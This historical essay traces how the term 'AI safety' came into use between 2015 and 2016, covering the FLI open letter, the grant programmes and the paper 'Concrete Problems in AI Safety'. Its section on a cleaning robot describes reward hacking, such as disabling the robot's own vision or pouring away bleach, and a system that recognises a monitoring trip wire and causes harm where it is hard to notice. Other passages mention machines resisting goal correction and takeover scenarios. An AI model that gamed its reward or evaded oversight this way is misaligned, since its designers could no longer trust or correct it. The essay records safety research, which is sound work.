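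In 2011 Yampolskiy had tried to present the problem as engineering, but he took little from safety engineering beyond formal proof. The priorities paper contains much more engineering, with working examples and a body of research for each of its four parts. Treating the long-term problems as extensions of the near-term ones is still optimistic, however. Russell and his co-authors admit that nobody yet knew whether or how to overcome the logical difficulty of having a system confirm that its successor is safe, which had troubled Yampolskiy and Fox.

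### Twelve uses of "safety"

The body of the published paper uses the word "safety" twelve times but never the phrase "AI safety". The January draft may have differed slightly. Five of the twelve uses are in the engineering term "safety-critical". One refers to the "safety benefits" of self-driving cars, one to "memory safety", a property of ordinary software, and one to the "social safety net".

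The other four uses of "safety" are all in the long-term half. Two are in the phrases "safety properties" and "safety guarantees", which refer to powerful systems. Another is in a mention of research that will matter for "long-term safety", the closest the text comes to naming a subject. The last refers to the machine's own "safety from disruption", one of the things Omohundro had expected almost any AI to seek.

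Russell and his co-authors used the word "safety" as Bostrom had, for a requirement that a system has to meet. They called the whole subject "robust and beneficial" AI.

### How people who disagreed could sign

The letter recommends more research without predicting the results. A signatory who wanted self-driving cars to stop at red lights and one who feared the end of civilisation could both agree that AI systems must do what people want. The attached paper is only a collection of examples, so signing the letter did not mean endorsing every item.

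The long-term half of the paper is also cautiously worded. It argues that if there is a "non-negligible" chance of AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, a modest amount of extra research is worthwhile, just as home insurance is, although most houses never burn down. This is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's claims about self-improving machines. The paper even quotes the AAAI panel's report of "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", so sceptics could find their own view in it.

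Selman was one such sceptic, although he had helped to organise the conference and had contributed to both documents. He told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to near-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said of a takeover by superintelligent machines that "it's not that big of a worry for us", and he thought research on it was a job for "a few people". He doubted that extra resources would make a system explosively more capable, because computer scientists know many problems that a machine can solve in principle but not in practice.

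Musk signed the same letter but saw the stakes very differently. "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur," he said in a video announcing a $10 million gift to FLI.

Tegmark's public remarks fit the wording of the letter. When FLI announced the gift, he said, "I love technology, because it's what's made 2015 better than the stone age". He described FLI's work as finding out how to get the benefits of technology while avoiding "potential pitfalls", a phrase from the letter. That July, in *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he said the trouble with the film *Terminator* was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

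These remarks would have reassured the technophiles who, according to one participant in the 2014 debate, heard "safe" as an accusation. The slogan may also have helped because "robust" sounded like engineering, whereas Muehlhauser had expected "beneficial AGI" to sound like the work of cranks with no mathematics. But Tegmark did not mention "safety" in any of these remarks, so they are not evidence that he considered the word for the letter and rejected it. He may have preferred to describe the goal in positive terms, as FLI's mission statement did.

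The letter's signatories included people who did not believe AI would cause a catastrophe, such as Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld, who also signed, had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", a line the priorities paper quotes with approval. Yet The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". He later surveyed AI researchers and argued that most did not see superintelligence as a threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* responded by defending Bostrom's book.

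### Headlines and hostile reactions

A few journalists described the letter in its own terms, as in CIO's calmly titled *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. WIRED chose a more alarming headline, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), and the business site socalTECH announced the gift as *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

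A Popular Science writer angrily singled out the headlines at CNET and the BBC, complained that neither outlet had interviewed the people behind the letter, and accused many journalists of lying to their readers. Krakovna told him she was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence, because FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. FLI nevertheless included both outlets in the list of press coverage in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

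After Musk announced his gift, the Popular Science writer added a correction admitting that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". The headlines had exaggerated the letter, though they were right about Musk. The writer had read the letter more carefully than the journalists he criticised, but its mild wording had misled him about what some of its backers wanted.

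Sceptical researchers also disliked the publicity. Musk had compared AI to "summoning the demon" the previous October, and Etzioni later complained to Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field" while investing in it. Another leading researcher, whom The New Yorker did not name, said he worried about intelligent machines no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". Jaron Lanier, who had already compared such fears to a religion, told the magazine that it was a mistake even to call the disagreement a debate.

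Some critics thought the project was hostile to AI. Russell and his co-authors noted that people had called their research agenda "anti-AI", which they "vigorously" disputed. In December 2015, after the think tank ITIF had compared them to Luddites, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that managing the effects of a powerful technology was "common sense". FLI had chosen its words carefully, but evidently still met the suspicion that the objector of 2014 had expected the word "safe" to arouse. Those critics were reacting more to the warning, and to Musk, than to any particular name.

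### What people called the subject that month

The clearest use of "AI safety" is in Musk's own statement. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Siegel reproduced on a robotics website on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The researchers had not used those words in their letter. Musk was shortening their phrase "robust and beneficial", and in the same statement he switched to FLI's preferred language, promising to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". On Twitter he wrote that he was "Funding research on artificial intelligence safety", as Sputnik reported in *Elon Musk Donates 10 Mln to Keep Artificial Intelligence Human Friendly* (2015). The words "Human Friendly" in that headline recalled the older name.

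Musk was already an adviser to CSER, so his choice of words is weak evidence of what people outside that circle called the subject.

The institutes at Cambridge and Oxford used "AI safety" to describe a group of researchers. On 11 January CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed, and named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as examples of the second group. The Future of Humanity Institute likewise listed "AI safety researchers" among the guests in Puerto Rico, separately from AI researchers in universities and companies, and described Bostrom's talk as being about "superintelligence safety research". FLI's slogan, "robust and beneficial", described what an AI system should be like, so it would not have worked as a name for these researchers.

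"AI safety" had a narrower meaning in these two reports than "safety" had in the priorities paper, where it mostly referred to the safety of things like cars and software. All three of CSER's examples worked on superintelligence. A computer scientist who verified a self-driving car's software would have counted as an AI scientist, even though verification came first in the paper's list of ways to make AI robust.

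"AI safety" was a common name in January 2015, especially among people close to the organisers, but it was not yet the only name or even the usual one in the press. Popular Science called the meeting "a three-day conference on AI safety", but WIRED called it an "AI ethics conference" and Bostrom an "AI ethicist". SocalTECH wrote of "unfriendly AI". CSER (2015) combined the two vocabularies and said that Musk's money was for "safe and beneficial development" of AI. Tegmark himself had a paper titled "Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge" in an AAAI workshop that January.

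FLI's public notices kept to the slogan at first. It titled its conference notice *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), and neither that notice nor the January newsletter contains the word "safety". The page headed "AI safety conference in Puerto Rico" is dated 12 October 2015 and still gives the conference's official title underneath. That date doesn't reliably show when FLI changed the wording, because FLI launched a new website that October, and its copy of the open letter also has an October date, nine months after the letter came out.

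By the end of December, FLI was using both names. Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about "AI safety" before the Puerto Rico conference, and that the year had brought "the beneficial AI movement" into the mainstream. She described Musk's money as funding an "AI safety research grants program" that would carry out "research for beneficial AI".

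## Grant programmes and the naming of a research field, 2015–2016

In January 2015 FLI invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's gift, so "robust and beneficial" now had to serve as a criterion for awarding grants. FLI and its co-funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, also needed a name for the researchers they chose. The call for proposals used "robust and beneficial", but by early 2016 both funders were calling the field "AI safety".

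### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education, law, ethics and economics. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required research to focus on "making AI more robust and/or beneficial" and not on "the standard goal of making AI more capable".

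The "and/or" made the slogan much broader. Software that helps a self-driving car see in fog makes AI more robust, whether or not it benefits humanity, and a study of taxation might make AI more beneficial without changing any software. FLI told applicants that any such project was eligible, even if its topic was not among the listed examples. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", but work on near-term problems could get the same priority if it was likely to be a first step towards a long-term solution.

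FLI was more direct about the danger in the call than it had been in the open letter. It wrote that building human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". But the call does not use the word "safety". FLI described its aims as "a significant expansion in the definition of the field", meaning AI research as a whole, and did not claim to be founding a separate field.

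The slogan spread with the call for proposals. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, quoted the eligibility rule. Bill Hibbard, an old critic of Yudkowsky, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list that February. His message, *Request for proposals* (Hibbard, 2015), kept the announcement's subject line, "Making AI robust and beneficial".

The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* answers applicants' questions, starting with whether the institute has a particular position on "AI safety". The answer directs readers to the open letter, which doesn't contain the term. Whoever wrote the question evidently expected applicants to know the term already.

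### What the money paid for

Nearly 300 people and groups applied. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2015 Annual Report* (2016), they asked for $105 million in total, about 15 times as much as FLI had to give. On 1 July FLI announced on its website that it planned to award about $7 million to 37 teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*), though the published amounts add up to about $6.7 million. More than a fifth of the money went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre under Bostrom.

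The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the grantees' summaries of their projects in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The following ten give an idea of the range.

| Lead researcher | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Policies for governments and industry on the long-term development of AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines that learn what people want by watching them | $342,727 |
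| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Simple mathematical models of superintelligent systems | $250,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | A machine that makes moral judgements | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their actions | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Dangers to financial markets from automated trading | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | What "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons requires | $136,918 |
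| Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne | How attackers can fool or corrupt learning systems | $98,532 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax and subsidy policy as the economy becomes automated | $76,318 |
| Bart Selman, Cornell | Whether superhuman intelligence is computationally feasible | $24,950 |

Russell's project continued the work on value alignment he had called for in November. A machine that infers what people want from what they do has to allow for their limitations. It should not conclude, for example, that people don't care about curing cancer because they haven't done it. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a similar problem. Existing methods for inferring preferences assumed that people choose the best available action, so they inferred the wrong preferences for anyone who procrastinates or acts on impulse.

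Fallenstein's project came from MIRI's agenda of December 2014. One aim was to develop a better model of a machine with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. She compared this to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote down a simple model of a multistage rocket in 1903, long before anyone could build one.

Other projects had little to do with superintelligence. Veloso wanted people to be able to ask a robot why it had done something, and correct it if the answer was bad. Webb studied a problem in public finance. As an economy becomes more automated, the state may need more money to support people without work, but taxing the people who are still productive discourages the effort that further progress depends on. Roff planned a public database of semi-autonomous weapons, so that diplomats could see which functions militaries had already automated.

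Some of the grantees disagreed with one another. One grant funded software at Cambridge for studying how a machine might prove that its own modifications were safe. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, wrote that such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world, "thus not proving much at all". He wanted to test whether a machine kept to its constraints when put under pressure as it learned. Selman, who had told Popular Science that superintelligent machines were not much of a worry, received a grant to examine whether they were feasible. Conitzer was trying to build the kind of moral machine that Yampolskiy had opposed when he proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011.

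### One name for 37 projects

None of the names discussed in 2014 fits the whole list. "Friendly AI" and "value alignment" are about a machine's goals, so they don't cover whether anyone should build a weapon that attacks exactly the people its commander chooses, since its goals could match his perfectly. Bostrom's "control problem" does not cover Webb's work on taxes. "Machine ethics" fits Conitzer's project well but not Rubinstein's, which is about attacks on software. "Robust and beneficial" covers everything, since FLI had used it to decide who was eligible, but it was not a name for a field or its researchers.

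"AI safety" doesn't fit perfectly either. Few people would call mass unemployment a safety failure, and a weapon can be very safe for its owner and still endanger others. But the name at least suggests preventing harm, which nearly every team was concerned with.

The grantees rarely used the phrase "AI safety". Four of the 37 project titles contain "safe", "safer" or "safety", four contain "robust" or "robustness", and four contain "ethics" or "ethical". None contains "beneficial". The full phrase "AI safety" appears in only one title and two of the published summaries. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote one of those summaries, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, wrote the other. Both already had ties to the people who worried about superintelligence. Titles and summaries describe particular projects, so a researcher could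 leave the phrase out without objecting to it, but most of these academics were able to explain their work to an interested funder without it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) applied the name "AI safety" to the teams it funded after it had chosen them. Its July 2015 announcement described the programme as "keeping AI robust and beneficial", and "AI safety" appeared there only in a remark Musk had made in January. In *And the winners are…*, published the same day, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the money would "help keep AI beneficial". By February 2016, however, FLI was reporting that researchers had applied "to be part of the new field of AI safety research" and that it had chosen "37 AI safety research teams".

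FLI kept its slogan, but in the report it tended to use "beneficial" for the cause it promoted and "AI safety" for the research field. That field now included someone who studied tax policy and several robotics experts, as well as people who worked on superintelligence.

FLI's website now makes the name look more official than it was. The heading of the page with the grantees' summaries includes "AI safety research program", but the announcement below it does not describe the programme that way. On a newer page, FLI calls the programme the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

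### Open Philanthropy's two vocabularies

GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created the Open Philanthropy Project to find causes where large gifts would do an unusual amount of good. In March 2015 the project made "risks from artificial intelligence" one of its priorities, and in August it announced a grant of $1,186,000 to FLI. Good Ventures' record of the grant, *Future of Life Institute*, is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction".

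GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains the grant, uses "risks from artificial intelligence" for the cause but "AI safety" for the field. It describes FLI's competition as an important step for "the nascent field of AI safety research", because the competition offered the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which research would prove useful, so it wanted experts from many backgrounds to try different approaches. It also worried that rejection might discourage talented applicants from doing research related to AI safety.

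Open Philanthropy's money mattered partly because Musk's gift had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. That made the gift almost impossible to spend in full if any of the projects lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the shorter projects and helped other applicants spread their budgets over a longer period. It later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off for funding when it decided to contribute.

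Dario Amodei, who had also taken part in the 2013 debate with MIRI, was by now a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He helped Howie Lempel, the programme officer in charge, read the first round of applications, and he joined FLI's review panel. He argued for sending 11 proposals on to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy did not identify the proposals, but it believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have reached the second round without him.

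The names "risks from artificial intelligence" and "AI safety" covered different problems. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year. He distinguished "accident risks", such as a powerful system pursuing a badly specified goal, from "misuse risks", such as a dictator using AI to hold on to power. He added that he did not think these risks applied to the AI systems of the day. His title therefore included misuse but excluded faults in existing systems, such as a malfunctioning robot arm. "AI safety" covers those faults, but it is an odd name for misuse, since the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants.

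In a companion post, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky introduced another term, "transformative AI", for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wanted something "more inclusive" than "superintelligence" or "AGI". Open Philanthropy was thus willing to define new terms when it wanted to be exact about its own concerns, but it used "AI safety" in its explanation of the FLI grant without defining it.

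Open Philanthropy also used both terms when it explained a $100,000 grant for FLI's general expenses in 2016. It called its own focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but described the Puerto Rico meeting as an "AI safety conference" and put FLI's plans for AI events under the heading "AI safety". It never fully switched to the shorter name, and its page about the cause was still titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2025.

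Open Philanthropy's use of the term is not good evidence of what outsiders called the field, however, because its staff had plenty of chances to pick it up from people who already used it. By August 2015 Luke Muehlhauser, who had argued for "AGI safety" the year before, was a research analyst at GiveWell. Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft FLI's research priorities and run its competition, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Open Philanthropy's disclosures also mention two proposals from MIRI and five applicants with past or present ties to the Future of Humanity Institute.

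GiveWell used "AI safety" in two senses in its explanation. It praised the review panel for favouring neither "mainstream academia" nor "the existing AI safety field", where the term means a small group that most academics did not belong to. Elsewhere on the page, the term means the young field that the grants were meant to bring those academics into. Both senses were reasonable while the field was changing, but a professor who accepted a grant might not have known whether he was joining the small group or the young field.

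Open Philanthropy knew that such broad wording was ambiguous. Its study of the cause, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), called FLI's research agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether the open letter's signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. If they had, it reasoned, their support was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they hadn't, experts were signing statements about the subject without much thought, which was also a reason to prepare for the worst. This reasoning is too convenient because it treats the signatures as grounds for concern whatever the signatories believed. A signature on a broad statement is better treated as weak evidence of support for research on loss of control.

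### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the grant after a year and a half of research. It repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in, to give a rough idea of how many researchers had come into contact with "AI safety ideas".

The numbers are less impressive than they sound, because a grantee could add to the total of 87 just by taking part in a workshop, and some of the 43 papers might have appeared without the grants. Open Philanthropy thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. It considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself, though it had not studied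 any of them in depth.

It also believed that the competition had prompted researchers in neighbouring areas to think about safety, and had increased the "perceived legitimacy and necessity of AI safety research". It did not know how large these benefits were or how much its own grant had contributed, but guessed that its share was fairly small because FLI would have run the competition without the extra money. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

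"Legitimacy" is the most relevant of these benefits to the history of the name, and the hardest to measure. A computer scientist who wins a peer-reviewed grant can list it on his CV, and his colleagues may take the subject more seriously because he works on it. In 2015 the winners included Veloso, a past president of the AAAI, and Tom Dietterich, its president at the time. But by then the field had also received money from Musk, and its conference had attracted several of the best-known people in AI. The review provides no way to tell how much of the new respectability came from the grants, and it doesn't address how much came from the choice of name.

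### Old research under a new label

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. It wanted researchers to look for and try to solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. It named no examples of such proposals, partly to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

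The Future of Life Institute anticipated opportunistic applications. Its guidance for applicants included a question from an imaginary researcher who wondered whether he could "repackage" his usual, fairly mainstream work. The institute replied that it was very sensitive to "fishing for money" and would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake.

The rule was hard to enforce because a proposal could be relabelled without saying anything false. Suppose a computer scientist has spent ten years teaching image-recognition programs to estimate how likely they are to be wrong. A robot that can detect when its vision is unreliable is safer than one that can't, so she can honestly describe her next paper as AI safety. She only has to rewrite a few paragraphs, and she might gain $100,000. Reviewers from her field can tell whether the research is good, but not whether she would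 have done it without the grant. They also can't easily disprove a claim that it is a first step towards controlling a superintelligence, because nobody knows what the later steps are.

A narrower label would have made it harder for researchers to present their existing work as safety research by changing only the vocabulary. If FLI had funded only work on "Friendly AI" in Yudkowsky's sense, applicants would have had to address what goals a machine more capable than people would have. But far fewer academics would have applied, and FLI would have lost people like Dietterich, who worked on how a system should behave in situations its designers hadn't anticipated. This was just the kind of work Open Philanthropy hoped to see.

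The call's vagueness also caused trouble for honest applicants, some of whom told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. The small budgets were probably a problem too. FLI's reviewers advised finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range, and ten of the 32 project grants were below that amount. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. That could support some work already under way but would hardly allow a laboratory to change direction.

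Relabelling existing work to get grants makes the number of "AI safety" papers or teams an unreliable measure of how much new work the money produced. Relabelling may still have had some benefits. A method for detecting when a vision system is unreliable may be useful under any name, and a researcher who adopts a field's name to get a grant may also start reading its literature.

### The letter from the National Science Foundation

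FLI had meant its programme to "complement, not supplement" ordinary funding. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, or for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Open Philanthropy nevertheless saw a possible success when both agencies took an interest in similar work.

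FLI plausibly influenced the NSF. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. It did not know whether the grant competition had played any part. It also suspected a link between FLI's publicity and a DARPA programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", but had no specific evidence.

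The NSF published its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) on 28 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its awards. It invited research on systems that recognise their own limits, predict their own breakdowns and repair themselves, in order "to ensure that intelligent systems behave as intended". The NSF's letter did not use the word "safety", but the research it described is close to the open letter's demand that AI systems do what people want, and closer still to Dietterich's project. Applicants had to compete with everyone else in the NSF's existing Robust Intelligence programme.

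## Adoption by AI laboratories and the US government in 2016

In October 2016, a little over a year after the NSF's letter, the White House published a report that used the term "AI safety" without explaining it. Between the letter and the report, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities had put "AI safety" in the title of a paper and described the subject in a way that did not depend on superintelligence.

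### A paper from inside machine learning

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways in which learning systems might cause accidents and suggested experiments on them. Of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, a laboratory Musk had co-founded in December 2015. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

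Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano already knew people who worried about superintelligence before they wrote the paper. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, and Amodei had since helped review FLI's grant applications. Christiano, who wrote the "AI Control" blog, had support from an FLI grant. The paper thanks Toby Ord, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky for discussions, and Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI for feedback. It is therefore poor evidence that researchers with no connection to the field had independently adopted the name "AI safety". But unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, its authors worked on learning systems themselves.

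Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, interviewed Amodei about the paper for an FLI podcast that August. Conn (2016) published the whole conversation in *Transcript*. Amodei said that machine-learning researchers had already studied parts of the subject, but in separate areas of the literature and often for one application at a time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about the far future from outside the field. He found their work "quite thought provoking", but he wanted to work in a "middle space" between their work and the existing research, on systems that people were already building or would build within a few years.

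Amodei and colleagues wrote about "accidents", by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design a system badly and put it to real use. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only vaguely, but the system does harm the designer did not expect. Amodei and colleagues added that people often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They apparently thought the name was already in circulation, and they used it in their title because readers would know it.

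The definition leaves out intentional harm. If a criminal trains a system to break into websites and it does so, it has worked as designed. Amodei and colleagues listed this kind of abuse among the related problems that deserved their own research, along with privacy, fairness, attacks on learning systems, and AI's effects on the economy. Some teams that FLI had recently described as doing AI safety research would not have qualified, such as Webb's, which worked on taxation, and Rubinstein's, which worked on how attackers corrupt learning systems. The definition sets no minimum or maximum amount of harm, so it covers accidents ranging from a broken vase to human extinction.

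### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It might learn by "reinforcement learning", trying different actions and repeating the ones that earn a numerical reward. The rule that sets the reward, called the "objective function", is the robot's only information about what its designers want. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by whether the rule was wrong, the rule was right but took too much time or effort to apply often, or the robot had not yet learned enough to avoid harm.

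"Negative side effects" come from a wrong scoring rule. If a robot earns points for moving a box across a room and a vase is in its way, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase loses it no points. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but in an office the robot could also damage walls, electrical sockets and many other things.

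Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the surroundings, though they found even this hard to define. The simplest version penalizes *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the difference between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so the robot isn't penalized for other people's changes. But doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

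"Reward hacking", which also comes from a wrong rule, means earning the points without doing the job. If the robot earns points when it sees no mess, it can disable its own vision. If it earns points for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes, like the vacuum cleaner in the research priorities paper by Russell and his co-authors. Its designers might also notice that cleaning well uses a lot of bleach, and reward the robot for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain.

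One possible defence is a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness in the system that the designers monitor. If the robot exploits this weakness, they know it is cheating and can stop it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, leave it alone, and cause harm elsewhere that is harder to notice.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of a correct rule that takes too much time to check in every case. A robot cleaning an office, for example, should throw away rubbish but keep people's belongings. If it asked about every object, its owner might as well clean the office himself, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers go in the bin and mobile phones don't. Amodei told Baum that such judgements can be subtle, since a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the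 day after.

Researchers could study this problem with existing software by having a program learn to play Atari games while giving it its true score only occasionally, so that it mostly has to rely on the score displayed on the screen. In a harder version, the program could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

"Safe exploration" concerns the harm a robot can do by trial and error. A robot experimenting with ways of mopping should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei said engineers had encountered this problem with real robot helicopters, which can crash and break while learning to fly.

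The last problem, "robustness to distributional shift", arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap if it had never encountered one before. It might also fail to detect its mistake. Some of the authors had seen speech-recognition systems trained on clear recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet assign high confidence to their answers.

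Amodei's most serious example was Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. He blamed this partly on training pictures that mostly showed white people, and said the software should have detected that the photos were unfamiliar.

Some of the proposed experiments were simple. To study side effects, researchers could build a small simulated world in which a program has to move a block past many vases. They would rearrange the vases before each attempt and see whether the program learned to avoid them without being told to. A graduate student could start on this at once, whereas much of MIRI's agenda needed new mathematical theory first.

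### What the paper did with superintelligence

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues observed that much of the public discussion had focused on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, and cited Bostrom's book. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

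"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not say the scenarios were impossible. It predicted that the difficulties it described would become more important as AI systems became more capable, and its conclusion called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes other groups with related interests. It lists the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", and says MIRI had studied some of the same problems at "a more philosophical level". A year and a half earlier, in January 2015, CSER had used "AI safety researchers" specifically for Bostrom of FHI and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI.

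Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about a machine far more intelligent than people, and had to rely on arguments and thought experiments because no such machine existed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shifted the subject to unintended behaviour in any system that learns. Such behaviour already occurred, so researchers could produce it deliberately, measure it and test remedies.

The larger danger was now presented as an extrapolation from the smaller ones. Amodei, the paper's first author, told Baum that if an AI more powerful than humans had the problems in the paper, some of the scenarios Bostrom described would result. He nevertheless had "a disagreement with the AI safety community", still using "AI safety" for the older, smaller group that worked on those scenarios. He called the disagreement tactical. He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme cases, but expected to learn more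 from experiments on present systems, because experiments can show researchers which parts of a worry are mistaken.

### How Google and OpenAI presented it

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. He called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He did not mention superintelligence or specify what the speculative discussion had been about, but MIT Technology Review explained that some AI experts thought talk of superintelligent software was harming their field, and that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way".

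OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), puts more emphasis on recruiting researchers. It describes preventing accidents as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do", very close to the wording of FLI's open letter. It acknowledges that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. OpenAI offered the five problems in response and hoped they would inspire more people to work on "AI safety research".

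The paper got a much calmer reception than the open letter. Amodei recalled headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", with no mention of killer robots. He said that even Oren Etzioni, a sceptic, had told a journalist that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought sceptics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness, because nobody could tell them how to work on the problem. Amodei may have remembered the praise best because the paper was his own, but Etzioni had no obvious reason to flatter him.

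Journalists praised the paper for its distance from the alarming scenarios, but Karnofsky (2016) recommended it as a step towards preventing them, in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He thought the paper would help people judge how tractable it was to reduce "potential risks from advanced AI". His organisation, Open Philanthropy, was one of the field's main funders and had made these global catastrophes a priority the month before. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

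Baum welcomed it as a contribution to "AI safety" and repeated the comparison with bridge-building that Yudkowsky had used to argue against the name. He credited the comparison to Stuart Russell.

### Whether the paper joined two concerns or hid one

There is a good case that Amodei and colleagues joined the two concerns honestly. The small accidents and the large ones may well have the same cause. They explained the broken vase in almost the same way as Russell had explained the danger of a badly specified goal in 2014. A robot whose objective covers only part of its surroundings gives no weight to the rest, and will cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. They also reused an example from MIRI's agenda, the circuit that became a makeshift radio. If the cause is the same, one name for both problems is reasonable, and it makes sense to study the cause where mistakes do little harm. They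 were also open about the larger worry, citing Bostrom and explaining why they were setting his scenarios aside.

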